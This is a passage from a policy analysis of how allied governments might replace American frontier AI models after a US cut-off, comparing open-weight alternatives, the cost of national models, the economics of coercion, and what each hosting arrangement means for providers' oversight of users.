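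| Frontier model | $3–5 billion for the computing cluster, then rising costs every year | Years | No ally has closed it | Withhold new chips |

An ally that runs a model itself can use it day to day outside US control, but will usually need American chips to expand its hardware or replace what wears out. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects, concludes that it is hard to imagine any computing project outside China being wholly independent of US technology in the near term.

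### Another American supplier

Most European customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June because it stayed available. A customer who switches loses little, and Washington keeps its safety leverage because an American host still sees the requests.

A second supplier protects customers against a dispute between the US government and one company, but not against restrictions on the whole industry. Officials had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before they lifted the controls on Anthropic. An ally that worries more about the US government than about any one company needs a model that nobody can withdraw.

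### Open-weight models and the size of the gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

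Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, runs its own evaluations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only cybersecurity. So does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch's data.

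| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | The best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (China) | 6 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months |
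| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |

All these comparisons are with models that American companies have released. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so an ally relying on open weights could be further behind the best American systems than the table suggests.

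Even so, the gap is short enough to change what a cut-off would achieve. Fable 5, which allies lost on 12 June, scores 323 on the index that Raschka uses, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. So 145 days after the order, an ally with no access to American models could have downloaded a model better than Fable 5, at least on general tests. By comparison, European manufacturers needed six years to get an ITAR-free satellite into orbit. The ally would still have been behind countries with normal access, because Fable 5.2 scored 368 by December.

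Running such a model is cheap compared with training one. Kimi K3, an earlier version, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have about 140 gigabytes of memory apiece, with no room left for users' requests. At $25,000 each, roughly the price CSIS used for the older H100, twenty chips would cost half a million dollars. A national service needs many copies of the model, plus buildings, electricity and staff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run sensitive work on its own infrastructure for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

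The ally would still depend on whoever publishes the next model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own machines. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government has to allow the same for later models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models too. Reports in July that it was considering such restrictions led to a letter of protest on behalf of 179 founders and companies, and then to a joint statement from Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others in favour of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained and enough hardware to run them.

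An ally that distrusts Chinese models could use Amazon's Ergo instead. Ergo reached Fable 5's score on 1 December, so choosing an American open-weight model over a Chinese one means waiting about three months longer, by Raschka's measure.

Chinese developers may depend on American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation from other models may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. If these developers rely heavily on distillation, American companies could slow the open-weight alternatives by getting better at blocking it, without cutting off any ally.

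### Kimi K3 and the gap in cybersecurity

Cyber-defence was the main thing European users lost in June, so general scores are only a partial guide to a substitute's value. The best public comparison from that summer is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026.

The evaluators used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The other test was the simulated corporate network that an early version of Mythos was the first model to break through, in April. Its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours.

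| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model took full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 32 per cent overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. However, Kimi K3 could not do the most damaging part of the work at all.

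The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. They ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so one success in ten attempts does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company.

In a wider comparison published shortly before, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short cyber tasks. On the simulated network, it roughly matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute warned that these results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

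By September at least one had gone much of the way. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that GLM is dangerous. But CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks, and Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap is close to Anthropic's.

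An ally using open-weight models would thus be defending its networks with tools roughly half a year older than the best. Woodward and Rogoyski think such tools are good enough for much routine work, such as sorting through logs, deciding what to patch first and reviewing code. In July, the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI models that were trying to hack into it, according to The Decoder. The half-year lag would matter more to a ministry trying to find an unknown flaw before an attacker does.

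### National models below the frontier

Most governments that want a national model start from another developer's weights and train them further on local languages and data. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at less than $10 million a model. The resulting model may suit local users better than a foreign service, but most of its ability comes from the original. A country that wants to keep up therefore has to repeat the work whenever a better open-weight model appears.

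A growing minority of governments back models trained from scratch, partly because they fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off. These now make up about 40 per cent of the national model projects that CNAS tracks, according to its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). All of them are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's size. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss-trained model, to translate confidential documents, and found that it translated better than a version of Meta's Llama.

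South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger attempts. A group led by SK Telecom, the company whose access to Mythos had alarmed the White House, released it in December 2025. Training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, and the whole project lasted about four months. The larger number of chips would cost about $38 million at $25,000 each, but an H200 probably costs somewhat more than that.

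As a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of one). A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ that the Diffusion Rule treated as the frontier.

But the shortage of chips does not fully explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, only about three times as many as A.X K1 took. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's scale, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. At the rate it achieved with A.X K1, the South Korean group could have done that much computing in about seven months.

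These figures leave out failed experiments, and Epoch's estimate is uncertain. Still, they suggest that a country could afford the computing power for a model about six months behind the frontier, and that it mainly lacks good training data and people who know how to use it. Chinese developers may also have benefited from distillation, a practice an allied government would be reluctant to copy.

### The cost of keeping up

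Matching the leaders is far more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a consultancy's estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. It also needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, and power and cooling equipment can take years to arrive.

The cluster costs much more than any one training run because its owner can use it for several runs. If a $4 billion cluster lasts four years, a three-month run uses about $250 million of its value. This fits their figure of hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model in 2026, though developers rarely publish their costs.

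Two trends determine how far an ally falls behind. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, or 3.5 a year since 2020. According to a 2024 estimate, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, which cuts the cost of matching an existing model by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

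Suppose that a frontier training run costs $500 million this year.

| | This year | Next year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching this year's frontier | $500 million | $177 million | $63 million |
| Training at the new frontier, if costs grow 2.4 times a year | $500 million | $1.2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Training at the new frontier, if costs grow 3.5 times a year | $500 million | $1.75 billion | $6.1 billion |

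An ally that waits a year can build today's best model for about a third of what it costs today. By then the leaders will be spending seven to ten times as much as the ally on a better model.

An ally that starts one year behind the frontier and spends a fixed $177 million every year will fall further behind. Its next model will be about a year and a half behind, and the one after that about two years. To stay one year behind, it must raise its spending as fast as the leaders do, although it only ever needs to spend 10 to 15 per cent as much.

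The calculation covers only the final training run, and it assumes the ally is as skilled as the leaders were when they built the earlier model. It could also be too pessimistic. The eight-month figure is two years old, and cheaper chips would reduce costs further. The best open-weight developers are only three to six months behind the leaders, probably because they learn from the leaders' published research and model outputs.

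The European Union has the most ambitious plan of any ally. It wants four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each as part of InvestAI, a programme that aims to raise €200 billion. At the consultancy's price, the gigafactories would cost $12 billion to $25 billion. Together they would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 that SpaceX's AI business already has at its Colossus 2 site alone. European industry also pays about twice the American price for electricity. Europe could probably train a model close to the frontier at one of these sites, but it would have to import the chips and keep replacing them.

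### What governments began before June and what they did after

Most of the relevant programmes are older than the cut-off.

| Government | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$2 billion for AI computing | 2024 |
| France | €25 million addition to the Adastra supercomputer, with 112 AMD chips | November 2024 |
| Britain | Plan for publicly owned, private domestic and foreign computing capacity | January 2025 |
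| EU | InvestAI and the gigafactories | February 2025 |
| Germany | JUPITER supercomputer, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips | September 2025 |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | December 2025 |

The British plan is the most open about relying on others. Chatham House says one of its three tiers is computing power abroad, supplied by foreign partners. Japan has made one of the largest investments. Together with the United Arab Emirates, it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI spending that governments have disclosed, though CNAS warns that these totals mix money already spent with plans that have only been announced. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's aim as a selective fallback, not a complete replacement for foreign AI.

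The rise in such projects also began well before June. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counted roughly 40 in 2024 and nearly 130 by January 2026. Chavez wrote in February that many governments were already hedging in case Washington restricted access or changed the rules. CNAS's latest count is 184 projects in 67 countries. Governments added 51 in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Only the last eighteen days of that period came after the order to Anthropic, so the order explains almost none of this growth, although fear of something like it explains some.

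After 12 June, the known responses were mostly about access to American models. France promised more money for its AI companies, but Britain reportedly lobbied for a list of approved countries, and the European Commission kept negotiating for Mythos. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said his country should "build some agency" in AI, and described the controls as "teething problems". CNAS's data stop in June, so they exclude any projects governments have started since. Large computing projects take so long to plan that six months may be too soon to judge.

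Most of the existing projects would not free a country from American suppliers. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS says these projects move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April. This may be a weak sign of growing independence. The partners CNAS lists for A.X K1 are all South Korean, but the model was built using Nvidia chips. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise, so some of the counted projects may never produce a working system.

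### Whether customers are moving to Chinese models

The most striking evidence of a shift is that Chinese open-weight models reached a share of about 61 per cent among OpenRouter's top models. GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used of the service's more than 400 models within two weeks of its release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026).

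OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. The service appeals to developers who compare models and switch between them, often to save money. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also leave out anyone running a downloaded model on private servers, which is what a cautious government would do. Because OpenRouter ranks models by the amount of text they process, a cheap model that developers leave running all day counts for more than an expensive one they save for difficult work.

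The price differences are large enough to explain much of the growth. UK AISI calculated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The ChinaTechNews.com article says Chinese models are also gaining customers across the United States, where export controls give customers no reason to leave American suppliers.

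Evidence from outside OpenRouter also shows that open-weight models are no longer a niche product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown a good deal in between. When a customer uses a Chinese model through Fireworks, an American host still handles the requests, so the developer's nationality is a poor guide to whether the United States has lost control of the model's use.

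National AI projects are a better guide to what governments are doing. Three-fifths of the foreign models these projects build on are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, used in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose their base model. Chinese models hardly featured before 2025 but are now used in projects in six countries: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. None of the six was among the eighteen close allies that the Diffusion Rule gave unlimited access to chips.

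This may change as older projects come up for renewal. Many governments chose Llama when it was one of the strongest open-weight models available, and Chinese models have since overtaken the American ones. A government starting today would have to accept weaker performance to avoid a Chinese base model.

### The case against building, as made for Australia

The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, argued after the June cut-off that Australia should not try to build a frontier model. Training one will probably cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027, and Australia has few natural advantages in the field. France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have invested heavily in domestic AI, but none has produced a model that rivals the leading American or Chinese ones.

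It also argues that second-best models are a poor choice for national security, where Australia needs the strongest tools with the least delay. It recommends that the government instead spend on critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data, while pressing Washington to give trusted allies priority access. If officials worry that users will bypass a model's safeguards, independent experts could test it and recommend fixes, with help from Australia's AI Safety Institute.

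The argument against Australia building its own frontier model is convincing, because even if it found the money for one training run, it would need several times as much for the next. But the alternative, relying on a close alliance with the US to earn priority access, is less secure than it sounds. Australia already had that alliance, and it lost Mythos on the same evening as everyone else.

An open-weight fallback would cover some of that risk for a small fraction of the cost. The data centres the centre recommends could run one, provided the government controlled them and kept its own copies of the weights. It would not meet the demand for the best tools, though. Australia had waited two months for Mythos Preview, while GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that Anthropic put in the same class, took about five. For a cyber-defence agency, waiting for access to American models was still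 faster, as long as access kept being granted.

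## How much safety leverage would be lost

An ally with an open-weight model ready to run would lose less if it were cut off from American AI, so it would have less reason to accept conditions in return for access. How much safety would suffer depends partly on whether the US government would have used those conditions to make AI safer. So far it has mostly used them for other purposes.

### Why coercion encourages exit

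*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two kinds of power that a government gains when much of the world's business runs through companies on its territory. It can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) and watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). A US-hosted model allows both. The June order used the chokepoint effect. Monitoring let Anthropic discover in 2025 that spies were misusing its coding agent, though the company, not the government, was watching.

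The United States used the internet extensively for surveillance but rarely cut off other countries' access. The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations wanted other countries to keep the internet open, so they mostly avoided pressing American platforms to serve political ends. In 2009 an official asked Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown during protests in Iran, but the request caused controversy and Washington did not publicly repeat it. American intelligence agencies, however, were collecting vast amounts of foreigners' data from the same industry. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 caused an uproar and some legal reforms, but European governments still relied on intelligence shared by the United States, and Europeans kept using American platforms. Allies may therefore tolerate monitoring for longer than a loss of access, although Europeans had few other platforms to move to.

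Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and coercion adds to the drawbacks. They cite China, which seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States moved to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains. This example and the study of Chinese importers by Liu and colleagues both concern a rival, which has more to fear from US coercion than an ally does.

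Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn a similar idea into a mathematical model, with financial services as the example. Governments first decide how much their firms may depend on the services of a dominant country, the "hegemon", and how much to subsidise a domestic alternative. The hegemon then demands money or other concessions from foreign firms and threatens to cut off any that refuse. Finally, the firms produce with whatever services they still have. A firm accepts the demand if

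V − T ≥ V₀

where V is its profit with the hegemon's services, T is the cost of the demand, and V₀ is its profit without those services. The hegemon can therefore demand at most V − V₀. A better alternative raises V₀ and so reduces what the hegemon can demand.

In the simplest version, the hegemon takes the whole difference. The foreign country then gains nothing from the service, so its government blocks the service in advance and the hegemon ends up with no power. The hegemon does better if it promises to take only a small share of V. Other countries then keep using its services, and both sides are better off than after a complete break.

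Clayton and colleagues call the complete break a stark result, and their fuller model predicts only a tendency to move away from the hegemon. They also assume that other countries believe the hegemon's promise. Such trust is hard to establish in practice, though *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) suggests that the international institutions the United States built after the Second World War partly served this purpose.

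The hegemon in the model asks for things that it wants for itself, but a safety condition can also benefit the ally. Canada, for example, would presumably want its companies to report serious AI incidents whether or not Washington asked. Washington needs much less leverage to obtain a condition like that than to obtain money or a change in foreign policy, so it could lose a good deal of leverage and still obtain the safety conditions that allies have little reason to resist.

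The model also suggests that power falls fastest when the first alternatives appear. Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between controlling 95 per cent of an input and controlling 85 per cent. In the kind of production function they use, if the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily buyers switch between suppliers) is 5, losing a supplier of 95 per cent of an input raises the input's effective cost by 111 per cent. The increase is 61 per cent for a supplier of 85 per cent, and 41 per cent for a supplier of 75 per cent. The first ten points of lost market share therefore weaken the threat to cut off supply far more than the next ten.

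Allies already have plenty of alternatives to American models for translation or routine coding, so the threat of a cut-off is probably weak there. In April 2026, American companies supplied almost all the models that could carry out a long cyberattack. By September, one open-weight model could do much of the same work. Washington has the most power over allies during the few months when only American companies have a new ability.

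### One cut-off in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how a single cut-off can change an ally's decision. Suppose that losing American models for a year would cost the ally $1 billion, and that a fallback using an open-weight model would prevent 70 per cent of that loss, or $700 million. The chips for the fallback cost $280 million and last four years, which is $70 million a year, and running it costs another $30 million a year, for a total of $100 million. Building the fallback is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a cut-off, multiplied by $700 million, exceeds $100 million, which means a chance above about 14 per cent.

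| | Before any cut-off | After one cut-off | Once trust has returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut-off each year, as the ally sees it | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected loss that the fallback prevents | $35 million | $140 million | $35 million |
| Yearly cost the ally could still avoid | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| Decision | Do not build | Build | Keep running it |
| Costliest condition the ally would accept to keep access | $1 billion | $300 million | $300 million |

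In the bottom row, the fallback is already built. It reduces Washington's leverage by 70 per cent even if the ally never uses it. The leverage doesn't return as soon as trust is restored, because the ally has already paid for the chips and needs only $30 million a year to keep the fallback. When the chips wear out after four years, the ally faces the full cost again and may let the fallback lapse.

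Reassurance is therefore more effective before an ally builds a fallback than afterwards. A promise that kept the perceived chance below 14 per cent would have been enough to stop the ally from building one, but to persuade it to close a working fallback, Washington would have to bring the chance down to about 4 per cent.

The loss of leverage would affect expensive safety conditions more than cheap ones. If reporting incidents and guarding model weights cost the ally $50 million a year, it would accept those conditions in all three columns, but it would accept a condition costing $500 million only in the first.

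It is unclear how much the June order raised the perceived chance of a cutoff. Euronews (2026) wrote that the order might have proved that Washington could shut out allies overnight, and that it confirmed one of Brussels' oldest fears. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks those fears are overblown. He sees the order as a knee-jerk response to an alleged jailbreak, and points out that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it. Woodward and Rogoyski reply to arguments of this kind that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it.

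Reiners is probably right about the motive, but that should not reassure allies much, because an accidental cut-off does as much damage as a deliberate one. An accident also gives Washington less leverage, because a threat gives an ally a reason to comply only if complying would keep its access. No ally could have kept Mythos in June by behaving better, so Washington got nothing from its allies in return for giving them a reason to build fallbacks.

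### What access has bought so far

Heim and O'Keefe proposed trading access for safety, with conditions beyond incident reports and secure data centres. According to Winter-Levy, countries that wanted American chips or weights might also have to set up a national AI safety institute and hold their companies to the G7's Hiroshima Process commitments. O'Keefe wanted the conditions to be "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI", which would exclude most of what governments usually bargain over.

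The actual deals, by contrast, appear to focus on keeping American technology out of rivals' hands. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with the Emirati company G42 reportedly included security protocols, and G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, concludes that the later terms between the US and Emirati governments "mostly protect U.S. technology from diversion". Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) describes the main commitments of the August 2025 framework as buying $40 billion worth of American AI chips and stopping the technology from leaking to countries of concern. Keeping chips away from the Chinese military does not make a European company test its models or improve their safeguards, though it may well make the world safer.

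The conditions that did concern safety have mostly failed or applied to Americans rather than allies. The Diffusion Rule's security requirements never took effect. In the 1990s, foreign customers had little reason to accept encryption with spare keys kept for American police. The June controls led Anthropic, but no ally, to make commitments on testing and reporting.

The best example of dependence helping security comes from banking. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began using its data to track terrorists. When the New York Times revealed this in 2006, allied governments stayed with SWIFT but demanded limits, and won European oversight of each request and a right of redress. The monitoring continued, but Washington had less freedom in how it operated. However, Europeans also wanted to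 catch terrorists, and SWIFT had no good substitute.

Washington has also used its position for purposes that many allies oppose. After it sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Khan reportedly lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected that evidence. The company had reportedly warned that the court would lose service unless it disconnected him. The case gives European officials a reason unrelated to AI safety to want another supplier.

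There is no clear public case of a foreign government adopting a safeguard against dangerous AI to avoid losing access to American technology. Some terms are secret, so such cases may exist. The leverage could also become more valuable. If a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, Washington might badly want every country with large data centres to check the centres' customers, and would then regret having used up its influence on other things. If allies moved to models outside American control, the US would mainly lose the option of using this leverage in the future.

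American AI companies already prevent harm by overseeing their users. A company hosting a model can catch an attacker in an allied country without any agreement between governments. If an ally switches models, how much of that oversight remains depends on what it switches to.

### Who controls the substitute

| | US-hosted model | Closed European model hosted in Europe | Open-weight model on a private server |
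|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see requests | The US company | The European company | The server's owner |
| Who can improve the safeguards for every user | The US company | The European company | Nobody |
| Who can stop a dangerous user | The US company or Washington | The European company or its government | The server's owner |
| Whether the developer can withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | Not from people who have downloaded it |

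A customer who moves from the first column to the second keeps most of the protection. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties also apply to American companies that sell in the EU, so a Dutch bank that replaces Claude with a French model of the same class is still protected by the same law. Authority over the host moves from Washington to Paris and Brussels. The US loses influence, but safety suffers only if the new host or its regulators are less competent or less willing to act.

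Smaller companies may be less competent at first, because they see fewer attacks and have fewer people to investigate them. The EU AI Act could also miss some models that matter. It presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's A.X K1 took fewer, and Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 did too, though it was only about six months behind the frontier. A European model of that kind could avoid the strictest duties unless the Commission put it in that class anyway. The Act also excludes models that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, which are some of the uses for which governments most want their own model.

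Moving to an open-weight model on a private server does reduce control, but UK AISI also lists benefits. No provider can change or retire a model the customer holds, and some safety research, including UK AISI's own, needs access to weights.

Most users of a large open-weight model may still rely on a company to host it. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss a letter in which the Little Tech Association, a group that favours open weights, argues that people will usually reach models of this size through specialised cloud companies. Those companies can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. At $25,000 each, they would cost $1.6 million, too much for most individuals but not for a government or a rich criminal group. Woodward and Rogoyski think these hardware requirements make organised crime and enthusiasts unlikely to be the main users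 of frontier AI in attacks.

The loss of safety leverage depends as much on which users leave as on where they go. A health ministry that moves its work to an open-weight model was never very likely to attack anyone. The main new danger is that a hacker or a rogue employee could misuse its server without a provider noticing. The people a provider most needs to watch can download the same weights whether or not the ministry stays with an American supplier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before frontier cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Keeping every ally on American models would not lengthen that window.

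An ally's departure could still harm safety indirectly. Governments that come to rely on open-weight models will probably resist limits on publishing them, even when a new model is much more dangerous than the last. The developers of those models would also gain customers and technical help. These indirect effects may be the greatest harm to safety from pushing allies out, but they are also the hardest to measure.

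### Safety cooperation without dependence

Governments can do some safety work together without depending on each other or threatening to cut off access. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, although neither government controls its Chinese developer. The results were useful to both governments and to any company deciding whether to use the model.

Britain's testing of American models is less independent, because the institute needs developers to give it early access. A developer can withhold access from a tester as easily as from a customer, and in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. Moving British ministries to another supplier would not in itself end the testing, because American companies benefit from having skilled outsiders look for faults.

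Wider groups also exchange research. Singapore held its second international scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names researchers from Japan's AI Safety Institute, from Fudan University, and from Huawei, a company that few channels controlled by Washington would have included.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. But promises from the companies that run the models may be more useful to an ally than the US government's signature.

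*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a discussion of that year's summits generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government safety institutes. It also describes a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions. Allies that fell out with the US could therefore discuss safety in other forums, some of them under Chinese influence.

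Cooperation of this kind produces information and shared standards. It complements a host's oversight but doesn't replace it, because a host can refuse a dangerous request or close an account.

### Keeping allies without losing oversight

Several proposals would give allies a reason to stay with American models. Some would preserve the provider's ability to monitor its users, while others would reassure allies by giving up some of that ability.

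| Proposal | What the ally gains | Provider's ability to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee | Less risk of a sudden cut-off | Unchanged, if the provider can still suspend abusive users |
| Published criteria | Knowledge of what could lead to a cut-off | Unchanged |
| Trusted-partner list | Earlier or more secure access | Greater, because the provider must verify users |
| Data centre in the ally's territory, connected to the provider | A slower and more visible cut-off | Much the same, if safety staff can see the logs |
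| Data centre in the ally's territory, cut off from outside networks | A system that is hard to switch off from abroad | Lost, unless the local operator takes it over |
| Confidential computing | Data that even the provider cannot read | Much reduced, unless filters run inside the protected system |

No American company can guarantee access by itself, because a government order overrides its contracts. Chavez therefore wants Washington to limit its own power. Under this proposal, Washington would cut off a trusted partner only for reasons such as sanctions evasion, diversion of technology, prohibited military use, a serious security breach or theft of model weights. The partner would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Washington would try lesser measures first, such as slowing the service, and would keep systems for essential public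 services running. If it wanted to restrict a whole model, as in June, it would have to justify the breadth of the order and choose the narrowest form that worked.

Chavez's list does not mention weak safeguards or a failure to report AI incidents, though it ends with "similar damaging actions". If Washington adopted it as written, an ally could probably ignore most safety requests and keep its access. Adding a few clear safety duties would fix this. The Emirates already have a promise, which officials called "ironclad", that American chips will keep coming as long as the country follows the security terms. Chicago Policy Review suggests a similar arrangement for models, in which allies would agree to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, checks on end users and limits on passing the technology on.

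The harder problem is that one administration can revoke what another has promised. Chavez notes that Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office. The power to cut allies off is in permanent laws, so Chavez wants Congress to write limits on that power into law too, after they have been tried in deals under the American AI Exports Program. In the meantime, a public promise at least makes a reversal embarrassing. Clayton and colleagues' model supports his main point, since it shows that a hegemon can gain by limiting itself, but only if others believe it has done so.

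Europe has asked for guaranteed access to American models and not received it. According to Reiners, Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked for this first when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration. The Europeans got an informal assurance that joining would not oblige them to copy American chip controls, such as those on equipment from the Dutch company ASML. Europe had some leverage because the United States needed its help with supply chains, but not enough to secure guaranteed access to models.

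Washington would lose less leverage if it published its criteria for controls. Woodward and Rogoyski call for this, along with advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. If the criteria included safety, they might even increase leverage, because an ally would know which safeguards it had to maintain. However, Washington would lose some speed and surprise, and a developer or customer could learn to stay just inside the limits.

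Trusted-partner lists help with monitoring because a provider has to know who the listed customers are, which makes misuse easier to trace. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend schemes that would let allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders keep access to AI models even when a government restricts everyone else. But lists put less trusted countries at a disadvantage. One industry source told Winter-Levy that national chip quotas could become a "trustometer", an explicit measure of how much Washington trusted each country. Governments near the bottom would have the strongest reason to turn to models outside American control, and their users are probably the ones Washington most wants American companies to monitor.

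Cloud companies already sell forms of local hosting. EU residents run Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, and Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Google offers a cloud that can run without a connection to outside networks. Chavez writes that these products make a cut-off slower and harder to hide but cannot prevent one.

Safety depends more on whether the developer stays connected to the people running its model than on where the model runs. A developer loses little safety leverage if a European team runs its American model in Frankfurt and can share warnings with it. But if the model runs on an isolated network, the developer can't see an attack in progress or fix a safeguard remotely, and its weights are in a building it doesn't control. A defence ministry may have good reasons to accept that arrangement, but it would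 need its own staff to monitor the model.

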